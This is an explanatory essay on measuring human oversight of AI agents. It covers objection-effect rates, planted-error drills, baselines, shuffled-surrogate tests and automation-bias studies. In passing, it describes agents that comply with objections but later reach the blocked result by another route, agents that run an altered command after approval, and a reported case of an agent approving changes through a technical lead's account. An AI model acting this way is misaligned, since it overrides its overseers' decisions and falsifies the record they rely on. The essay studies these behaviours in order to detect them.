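Recording the operator's judgement before the advice appears, as the switch fraction requires, shows how the advice affects each decision instead of only its average effect. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images and could revise them after seeing the AI's answer. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they switched to its answer in 395 of those (79.2%). Overall, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

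In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had been correct and the AI had given the same one, so the AI's answer can't have led them to abandon it. People change their minds when they look at a case again, so such a study needs a comparison group that gets a second look without any advice. Otherwise, it will count ordinary changes of mind as AI influence whenever they happen to move towards the AI's answer.

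Recording an operator's first judgement can also change the behaviour it measures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard because people who have already committed to an answer are less likely to anchor on the agent's view. Operators who write down an answer first may therefore be less influenced by advice than they usually are. An organisation can check for this by asking for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. If final decisions match the advice less often in those cases than in the rest, recording a first judgement is probably reducing the system's influence.

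### Whether objections change what the system does

Influence in the other direction depends on what happens after the operator objects. The objection-effect rate covers rejections, corrections and stop commands:

objection-effect rate = objections that changed what the system then did ÷ objections made

An agent may abandon a bad plan unprompted, so a tester who watches only sessions with an objection could overstate the objection's effect. To measure the effect, the tester can save the state of a session, make two sets of copies and send the objection to only one set. Suppose the agent was about to clear a test database. It leaves the database alone in 19 of 20 copies with the objection and in 8 of 20 without it. The objection raised the share of safe runs from 40% to 95%, an effect of 55 percentage points.

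The tester also has to watch the agent until the task ends. If the agent immediately obeys 46 of 50 objections but later reaches the same result by another route in 9 of those 46 cases, its compliance rate is 92% for the next action and 74% for the whole task.

Tests of stop commands should also measure the delay from the command to the last action with an outside effect, including actions that the agent had already queued or handed to another program. An average can obscure a dangerously slow stop. If nine stops take one second and the tenth takes 40 seconds, the median is one second, but an agent that acts every two seconds takes 20 more actions during the slow stop.

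Live logs give a biased sample of objections, because operators stop making the ones that never work. If the agent always ignores an operator's requests for shorter functions, the operator eventually stops asking, and the share of logged objections that succeed rises. Inserting scripted objections at random points avoids this bias. Some can be harmless, such as a request to use a different file name.

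*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes an audit that follows one action through the approval gate to its lasting effect. The auditor checks whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs new approval. The last check catches an agent that gets permission for one command and then runs an altered version. The author's own approval queue failed the audit, but one case doesn't show how common such failures are.

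Sometimes the approval doesn't come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that had begun to require someone other than the author to review each code change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged after that, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, so a log would list the lead as the approver.

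An organisation has to test both directions because a bad action can get through if either fails. If an operator notices 80% of bad actions and 74% of their objections work, they prevent about 59% of bad actions, assuming that objections to bad actions work as often as other objections. Testing only the operator or only the agent would overstate this as 80% or 74%.

### Planting an error without causing harm

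Whether operators notice bad actions is the hardest part to measure in real work, because nobody has a full list of the errors they missed. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills that deliberately worsen an AI system's output to test whether users follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. The faults should be ones that similar people catch when they work without the system, because a reviewer who misses a fault they could not have found unaided has not relied too much on it.

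Testers first choose a fault, which should resemble the system's real mistakes, matter if it gets through, and be wrong beyond dispute. The last requirement rules out many candidates. When reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Testers should therefore keep only faults that several experts independently reject. To create the fault, testers can edit an output by hand or instruct a model to make the mistake. Hunter and colleagues got GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to give a confident but wrong explanation of a heart sound that it would typically have diagnosed correctly.

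The next test is whether the operator blocks harmful actions. For a coding agent, the tester might change the address in a harmless command so that it appears to erase the live database instead of the test copy. The tester must disconnect the approval button for that prompt from the agent, so that nothing runs whatever the operator answers. Hunter and colleagues would let users suspend such drills during emergencies. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment, because misleading an operator of the real system is never safe.

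The tester should ask reviewers for a reason or a correction when they reject the planted command, because a reviewer who rejected it for its formatting has not found the fault. Planted errors measure only the hit rate, so the tester also needs outputs that experts know to be good to measure the false-alarm rate.

The debriefing should follow immediately. The operator learns which output was false and how it could have been spotted, and receives the genuine one. The tester also removes the false output from the agent's history, where it could affect later work. Hunter and colleagues warn that without a debriefing, operators may start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. For operators who keep missing errors, they suggest a warning and then training.

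The main example is a hypothetical clinic where an AI drafts replies to patients' emails. In about one draft in a thousand, the system would insert a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the software would block it and flag the doctor as possibly relying too much on the AI.

Hunter and colleagues outlined a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students but did not run any drills. One group would work without AI, another with AI, and a third with AI plus one or two drills. The closest experiment since is by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants resolved more silent defects after seeing their first results. That improvement is encouraging, but practice alone might explain it because every participant received the feedback.

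*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests periodically planting wrong actions, and intercepting them, to measure how many reviewers catch. If a bank's reviewers approved actions by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than "human-approved", even if the software required a click for each approval. The paper is a working draft and reports no catch rates.

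### Twenty years of planted bombs

Airports have far more experience with this method. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. When a security officer presses a button to report a suspected threat, the screen immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also appears after a miss. Under European Union rules, officers who catch too small a share of the projected items must retrain.

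*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers whose projection hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

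This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a real skill. But the average hit rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than for projections, so an officer's score on projected threats overstates how many real ones they would find. Covert tests also cover tasks that projections can't, such as searches by hand.

### How many planted errors are enough

If an operator catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. (These figures use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples.) More errors narrow the interval slowly:

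| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75–84% |

If the same operator catches 20 of 30 in the next quarter, chance alone could easily explain the 13-point drop. Checking the results repeatedly as they arrive needs further care, because each check adds to the risk of a false alarm.

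If one draft in a thousand contained a planted error, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see one every 20 working days. Collecting 30 would take 600 working days, more than two years, and both the doctor and the AI may have changed by then. A clinic with 30 such doctors would collect 30 errors in a month, enough for a rough estimate of the clinic as a whole but not of any one doctor.

Comparing individuals takes more data still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. About 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication. The standard formula for a test made k times as long is

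new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the old reliability. Doubling 100 projections to 200 raises it from 0.7 to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training. A manager who disciplined a doctor for missing two planted errors out of three would be acting mostly on noise.

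### Are planted errors too easy, and do they do damage?

The airport results confirm that planted faults can be easier to detect than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had officers rate 600 projections, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those onto bags.

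The visual flaws affected detection less than the choice of bag did. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers and estimated that removing threats' unnatural alignment would lower the overall detection rate by about one percentage point. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered it by about ten. For a coding agent, this suggests hiding faults in long, complicated changes as well as short ones, and copying faults that reviewers have missed before. Even then, the catch rate is safer for comparing months or teams than for estimating how many real faults people catch.

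Planted errors also make the system look worse than it is. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five induced errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid $0.50 for a success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Those error rates, from 10% to 50%, are far above what a drill needs. If 2% of an agent's outputs are bad, planting one error per thousand outputs raises the total to 2.1%, while planting one per fifty raises it to about 4%. A higher rate gives faster results, but it also changes how many errors people catch, since they find frequent faults more easily than rare ones. Debriefing operators helps with trust, because they can then disregard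 the planted errors when judging the system.

Operators may learn to recognise the plants. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates on projected images rose over the four years, but the data could not show whether officers had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some could stay in use for years. A tester can check for familiarity by comparing catch rates for new and old plants. If people catch 90% of the old ones and 70% of the new, 70% is closer to their real ability. An officer who has just found a projected image may also assume that the bag contains nothing else, so a drill for coding agents should sometimes plant a second fault in the same change.

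Finally, planted errors use up reviewers' attention and goodwill. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more actions arrive, and finds that safety is highest when the system sends only some of its actions for review. Adding planted errors to the queue could therefore cause reviewers to miss real ones. Altering an output that the reviewer would have seen anyway adds much less work. If review and debriefing together take three minutes per planted error, 30 of them take an hour and a half.

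Staff goodwill is harder to measure. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that staff may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment, and recommend monitoring morale. Employers can tell staff that drills happen without saying when, as airports do, and can involve them in choosing the faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If a miss instead counts against someone's pay, operators have a reason to warn each other about the current planted faults, and the catch rate will rise without anyone reviewing more carefully.

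## Baselines for ordinary variation

If an operator rejected 8% of an agent's proposals in March and 5% in April, they may have stopped paying attention. But the agent may also have improved, the work may have become easier, or the difference may be chance. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the range a measure takes for a given operator and kind of case when nothing is wrong. Several things move the measures while control is intact:

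| Source of variation | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between operators | One reviewer rejects twice as many sound proposals as another | A code for each operator, their role and experience |
| Practice | Familiar commands take less time to review | Number of similar cases already reviewed, dates of training |
| Case difficulty | Large changes attract more objections | Type, size and risk of each proposal |
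| Time of day | Rates change over a shift | Clock time, time since the last break, place in the queue, who set the order |
| Interface changes | A better summary shortens reviews | Interface version, permission settings, date of each change |
| New model versions | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Model version and instructions, expert ratings of a sample of outputs |
| Chance | A rate calculated from 20 decisions jumps about | Number of decisions behind each rate |

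An organisation has to start keeping records before anyone suspects a problem, because it may be impossible to work out later which summary an operator saw. Case difficulty should be rated from the proposal itself, or by someone who doesn't know how the operator responded. If the analyst judges difficulty by how long the operator spent on a case, an operator who stops reading will seem to have received easier cases.

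### Comparing operators with their own past

Suppose one reviewer usually rejects 12% of proposals and another 4%, and this month both reject 8%. The team average is still 8%, and both reviewers match it. But the first is rejecting proposals a third less often than usual, and the second twice as often. Only a comparison with each reviewer's own past shows either change. Self-ratings have the same problem. Dissanayake and colleagues found that ratings of thoroughness were informative only when compared within one person.

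The past cases also have to resemble the present ones. An operator's record on small edits by last year's model is weak evidence of how often they should reject database changes by this year's. However, matching on operator, kind of case and model version can leave only a few dozen decisions, too few for a reliable rate.

A multilevel model deals with this by estimating all the operators' rates together, and pulling each one towards the team average by an amount that depends on how much data the operator has. In its simplest form,

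estimated rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × team average

w = B ÷ (B + C/n)

B is the variance of the true rates between operators, C is the chance variance of a single decision, and n is the operator's number of decisions. Say the team average is 8% and operators' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so B is 0.0009. For a yes-or-no decision with an 8% rate, C is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. Two operators have each rejected 14% of proposals:

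| | Rejections | Weight on own rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operator | 7 of 50 | 0.38 | 10.3% |
| Experienced operator | 140 of 1,000 | 0.92 | 13.5% |

The model attributes much of the new operator's high rate to chance, but very little of the experienced operator's. A fuller version can include case type, model version and time since a break, and can allow operators to learn at different speeds.

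Borrowing data from other operators to estimate a new operator's rejection rate can hide that the new operator is unusual. An operator who approved their first 50 proposals without reading them would get an estimated rejection rate of about 5%, which looks normal. The analyst should also check the raw count, since an operator with a true rejection rate of 8% would reject none of 50 proposals only about 1.5% of the time.

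### Adjusting for the mix of cases

An overall rate can change when nobody's behaviour has changed, because the mix of cases is different. In this invented example, an operator reviews 1,000 proposals in each of three months:

| | Overrides of routine edits | Overrides of database changes | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 11% |
| June | 16 of 800 (2%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 5.6% |
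| September | 5 of 500 (1%) | 51 of 500 (10.2%) | 5.6% |

Between March and June, the overall rate falls by almost half because the agent proposes more routine edits. The operator treats each kind of proposal exactly as before. Between June and September, the overall rate stays the same, but the operator overrides about half as often in both categories. Someone watching only the last column would investigate unnecessarily in June and miss the change in the operator's behavior in September.

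To adjust for case mix, the analyst fixes a standard mix and applies each month's category rates to it:

adjusted rate = Σ (category's share of the standard mix × override rate in that category)

The adjusted rate, weighted by March's even split, is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11% in June, the same as in March, and 5.6% in September. The September drop could still reflect a less careful operator or a better agent, and an expert audit of a sample of proposals would help distinguish the two.

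The adjustment is only as good as the categories. If database changes became simpler over the summer, that category's 20% rate would fall, and the adjustment would not remove the effect. Finer categories help until each contains too few cases. A multilevel model can then share information between categories, as it does between operators.

### Fatigue or scheduling in a parole court

A long dispute about Israeli parole judges shows how easily an analyst can mistake an effect of case order for a change in the judge. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after the break.

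Danziger and colleagues compared each judge's own rulings within sessions, and every judge was more likely to rule favourably at the start of a session than at the end. They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then make the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where they are. Favourable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and had longer written verdicts. The researchers counted postponements, which made up almost half of the unfavourable rulings, as decisions to keep things as they were.

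This explanation requires that later cases were no weaker than earlier ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was effectively arbitrary, because it depended on when lawyers arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Their results held after they controlled for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

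Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon challenged this after interviewing people involved in the hearings. According to *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022), they reported that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. In their data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. A session that began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones would therefore show the success rate falling from 35% to 15% without any change in the judge. That would look like a strong fatigue effect, but it is less than a third of the fall in the original study.

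Danziger and colleagues replied that their result survived when they included legal representation in their analysis. Chatziathanasiou objects that they did not say whether the effect became smaller, and that they had data on which prison each prisoner was held in for only five of the 50 days.

If judges choose when to stop, their rulings could show a false fatigue effect even when cases come in random order. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulated a judge who never tires and makes no mistakes. Cases arrive in random order, and 36% of them deserve a favourable ruling. The judge ends the session when the next case looks too long for the time remaining, and starts the next session with that case.

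Favourable cases take longer, so they fit less often into the last few minutes of a session. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Favourable cases therefore make up about 13% of the cases short enough to start, compared with 36% of all cases. The simulated favourable rate fell steeply towards the end of sessions, much as the real rate had.

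Danziger and colleagues had also left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, because small numbers would have made the figures unreliable. In Glöckner's simulations, dropping those cases made the fall steeper. It also produced a fall of roughly 15 percentage points for a judge who could not tell how long the next case would take, when similar rulings had a slight tendency to follow each other. But his account does not explain all of the data. The simulated sessions began at about 45% instead of 65%, and it is hard to see why judges would postpone long cases to the next morning, when the real rate was also high. He estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points.

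In another reanalysis, *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) accepted that the order was random and reproduced the falling rate from the original data. They then tested the fatigue theory directly. If granting parole is more tiring than denying it, a judge who has granted more requests in a session should be less likely to grant the next. The data strongly contradicted this prediction when they assumed that all judges tire in the same way, but only for some judges when they let each judge differ. They conclude that there is little support for this theory of fatigue, though a broader one could still fit.

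Chatziathanasiou reviewed the dispute in 2022 and judged the original result not credible. Two of the original researchers have since analyzed newly collected cases from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied 804 rulings and found that the chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on, at most half the original drop. They suggest that part of the difference may come from keeping the last cases in the data.

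Before any adjustment, the share of prisoners with a lawyer was 17 percentage points higher among the first three cases in a session than among the rest. Having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole, so this imbalance would explain a difference of only about 3 points between the two groups' parole rates. Meier and colleagues reweighted the cases to remove the imbalance, and the effect of order remained. The other case characteristics they checked, such as sentence length and behaviour in prison, showed no clear relation to order.

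Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges put off long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should take longer, but they found no marked difference. The fall became smaller but did not disappear when they dropped the first three or last three cases of each session.

Based on the newer data, judges probably did become less favourable later in a session, but by much less than the 2011 figures suggested. Scheduling and the choice of which cases to drop probably explain part of the original fall. Nobody has shown that fatigue explains the rest, since judges' moods, hunger or unrecorded differences between cases could also have contributed.

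An analyst could easily make the same mistake with an operator's log. Suppose a reviewer puts off large, complicated changes that arrive just before a break. Large changes contain more faults, so the rejection rate will fall before each break and jump after it, even if the reviewer is equally careful all day. The analyst needs to know when each proposal arrived, when the reviewer opened it, whether they put it off and who chose the order. Assigning proposals to reviewers in random order, and not letting them postpone any, would remove most of the problem.

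### Shuffled data and the level of chance

Meier and colleagues also checked whether their result could be due to chance by randomly reassigning cases' positions 500 times and recalculating the effect after each shuffle. The real effect was large compared with the shuffled ones. Analysts test transfer entropy in a similar way, comparing the estimate with estimates from surrogate data, which are the recorded data shuffled to destroy any link between the two series.

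The comparison is necessary because the usual estimate from counts cannot be negative, so chance patterns in the log push it above zero even when neither party influences the other. If the target has a kinds of move, the source has b, and the analyst uses one past step of each, the average estimate with no influence is approximately

(a − 1) × (b − 1) × a ÷ (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of steps. For a log of 1,000 steps with two kinds of move each, this is 0.0014 bits. With five kinds each it is about 0.06 bits, close to the 0.08 bits per step from the operator who changed an instruction once in a hundred steps and whom the system always obeyed.

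In a standard test, the analyst shuffles the source's moves, leaves the target's in order, recalculates the transfer entropy, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. If at most nine of the 200 shuffled estimates equal or exceed the real one, the analyst reports influence. When the source has no influence and every order of its moves is equally likely, the analyst will still report influence about 5% of the time (10/201).

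### False influence between drifting series

When behaviour drifts, the possible orderings of a log's steps are not equally likely. Suppose an operator comments on 80% of proposals in the first half of a log and 20% in the second, while the share of the agent's proposals that are large also drops from 80% to 20%, for an unrelated reason. Within each half, neither party responds to the other. But a comment makes it more likely that the step is from the first half, when large proposals were common, so it helps to predict the size of the next proposal. The transfer entropy from operator to agent is therefore about 0.05 bits.

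A standard shuffle spreads the operator's comments evenly over the whole log. In a log of 1,000 steps, the shuffled estimates are then close to 0.001 bits, so a real estimate of 0.05 bits looks like strong evidence of influence. Shuffling comments only within each half of the log keeps the drift between the halves. The shuffled estimates are then also about 0.05 bits, and the real estimate no longer stands out.

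In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured how often drift produces false findings. They trained software agents to play two games, a social dilemma about whether to cooperate and a race in which agents had to coordinate. The agents began by choosing moves at random, and the share of random moves fell to 2% after about 7,800 of 12,000 rounds. For each game, the researchers then tested 2,000 pairs of agents taken from separate runs, so neither agent in a pair could have influenced the other.

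The standard test reported influence in 100% of pairs from the social dilemma and 99.95% of pairs from the race. Giving each agent a different rate of decline did not help, and neither did shifting one whole series in time instead of shuffling it. Ignoring small values would not have worked well either, because the false findings had a median of 0.012 bits, larger than some of the real links between agents that had played together.

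Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies, with these false-positive rates:

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learning agent per run | Social dilemma, four per run | Race, four per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and include the block in the formula | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

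Shuffling within blocks was the only remedy that brought the false positive rate close to 5% in both of the original games, and it kept all the data. The rate was still about twice the intended level when four learning agents played the social dilemma. The blocks have to be short enough for behaviour to be fairly steady inside each one. In a smaller test on the social dilemma, the false positive rate was 78% with four blocks and 16.5% with eight, while anything from 16 to 256 blocks worked about equally well.

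The method had a low error rate but still detected most real links when one agent's move affected another's next move. When the researchers added such links at one moderate strength, it found 82.5% of them in the social dilemma and 89% in the race. It did worse in a test where one agent affected others mainly through a gradual trend. Shuffling within blocks detected 43% of those links, and discarding the early rounds detected 58%. Slow influence looks much like drift, so shuffling within blocks preserves it in the surrogates, and the test treats it as normal.

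The experiment involved no people, so applying it to human oversight is an inference, but the conditions are similar. Operators approve faster with practice and perhaps less carefully when tired, and the model's proposals change when the developer updates it. Both series then drift for separate reasons, and a standard shuffle would probably show influence in both directions. Analysts should shuffle within blocks that end at every model update or interface change. If operators tire during a shift, each block should also be much shorter than a shift.

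Slow influence is a more serious problem here, because the change an organisation most wants to detect may be slow. An operator who adopts the system's standards over a year could pass a test that shuffles data within each week. Withholding the system's advice in a random sample of cases every few months would be a better way to look for such a change.

### Choosing a baseline period

A baseline should begin after the operator has learned the tool, but the analyst shouldn't assume that behaviour settles by a set time. In the race, Papadopoulos and Psannis found that only 57% of the agents' series passed a test for steadiness, even after the random moves had levelled off. The analyst can plot the operator's approval rates and review times for each kind of case, and start the baseline only when both measures have stopped rising or falling.

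The baseline period should also cover the ordinary cycles of the work, such as complete weeks and at least one busy stretch before a release. If it includes only quiet days, normal activity around the first deadline will look like a loss of control.

The baseline period must be longer if smaller changes matter. An operator who overrides 10 of 200 proposals has an override rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 9%. With 50 overrides in 1,000 proposals, the rate is the same but the interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%. A fall to 3% would be hard to recognise against the first baseline but might be detectable against the second, if the later period also contained enough decisions.

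These intervals assume that decisions are independent, but decisions made on the same day usually aren't, because they share a deadline, a task and the operator's mood. If the operator's underlying rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average over five days has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, however many proposals the operator reviews each day. Over 40 days, this part of the error falls to about 0.5 points. A thousand decisions spread over two months are therefore a better baseline than a thousand made in one week.

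The model or the interface is also more likely to change during a longer period. After a major update, the old baseline may no longer apply, and a new one would take weeks to collect. The organisation can shorten the wait by running both versions for a while and randomly assigning tasks to them. The difference between an operator's rates with the two versions shows how much the update itself has changed the measure.

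The greatest risk is that the baseline already includes poor review. If an operator catches only 40% of planted errors during the baseline, an alarm that compares them with their own past will not go off while they keep catching 40%, and might go off if they improve. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive findings by the second year, but their judgement could have been worse in either year. Using the second year as the baseline would make its lower rejection rate the norm without establishing that it was right.

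Outcomes can sometimes show which period's decisions were better. Meier and colleagues found that prisoners who got parole because they appeared early in a session were less likely to return to prison than similar prisoners who were denied it because they appeared late. If the order of cases was as arbitrary as they argue, the more generous rulings at the start of sessions were better for these borderline cases, at least as measured by returns to prison. Anyone who used the end of a session as the baseline would have treated the worse decisions as normal.

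A baseline that is updated every month can hide a gradual decline. Suppose an organisation compares each month only with the month before and investigates any drop of more than 5 percentage points in the share of planted errors caught. An operator whose catch rate falls by 3 points a month would go from 80% to 50% in ten months without triggering an investigation. To prevent this, the organisation can keep the original baseline for comparison and also set a fixed minimum based on what the task requires. If the task requires a catch rate of 70% and an operator catches only 12 of 30 planted errors (40%) during the baseline period, the organisation should fix the problem and start the baseline again.

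## Evidence that reviewers defer to wrong outputs

Review during a baseline period could realistically be poor. Since the 1990s, experimenters have given people faulty machine advice along with the information they needed to recognise the fault, and many people followed the advice anyway. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a code reviewer might approve a harmful deletion because an automatic checker recommended it (commission), or overlook a leaked password because the checker raised no warning (omission).

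### Bias, complacency and reasonable reliance

Automation bias can produce both errors. Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A reviewer who never opens the changed file is complacent, while one who reads the faulty line, has doubts and still sides with the checker shows automation bias without complacency. Both approve the change, so approval alone doesn't show which problem an organisation has.

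Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention links them. On their account, people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever a reliable machine seems to be handling, so they miss its failures. Attention also includes how deeply people process what they see, so someone can look straight at a gauge that contradicts the machine and still not take it in. If they are right, making the contradicting evidence visible will not always be enough for reviewers to catch an error.

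Accepting a wrong output can also be reasonable, as it was for the dairy operator whose alerts were almost always true and burdensome to check. It is automation bias if the person had a better option, such as a quick check that would have exposed the mistake. Experimenters therefore need to establish both whether people accepted the wrong answer and what they could have found out.

### Wrong directives on simulated flights

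Skitka's experiment satisfied this condition. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always right.

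Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

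Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none. The group still did better overall than the students without the aid, with about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. If mistakes on those twelve had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on ordinary events, the students would have been better off without the aid.

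The errors were more closely related to how students saw their own role than to their confidence in the aid. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. Excessive confidence doesn't explain the errors, because the students estimated on average that the aid had given notice of only 81% of events, when it had done so for 94%.

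A second experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Some students worked alone, and others had a co-pilot who helped monitor the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither a co-pilot nor the word "Verify" beside each directive made a significant difference to either error. Students told to verify every directive still followed 3.31 wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told only that they could verify. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced the number of wrong directives followed to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of missed events. These results cast doubt on the assumption that adding a second approver or a reminder will ensure that someone checks.

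Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an operator's sincere statement that they checked the screen is weak evidence that they did.

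### Mammogram readers given wrong suggestions

Medical experiments show the same problem among specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

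| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. If these rates apply to the set of 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of it correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

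However, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these radiologists with radiologists reading without the system. If the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read, the radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway, and the least experienced might have made the most. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence that the suggestions influenced them. When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones.

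In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would be wrong on almost half. It had missed cancer in 14 and flagged something suspicious in another 14 where the woman did not have cancer.

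| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of those the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women cleared, of those the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

The first row looks like a large effect of false reassurance. The second is surprising because readers cleared more of the healthy women the AI had flagged, whereas deferring to it should have led them to clear fewer. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them despite the flags. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI prompts, which had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

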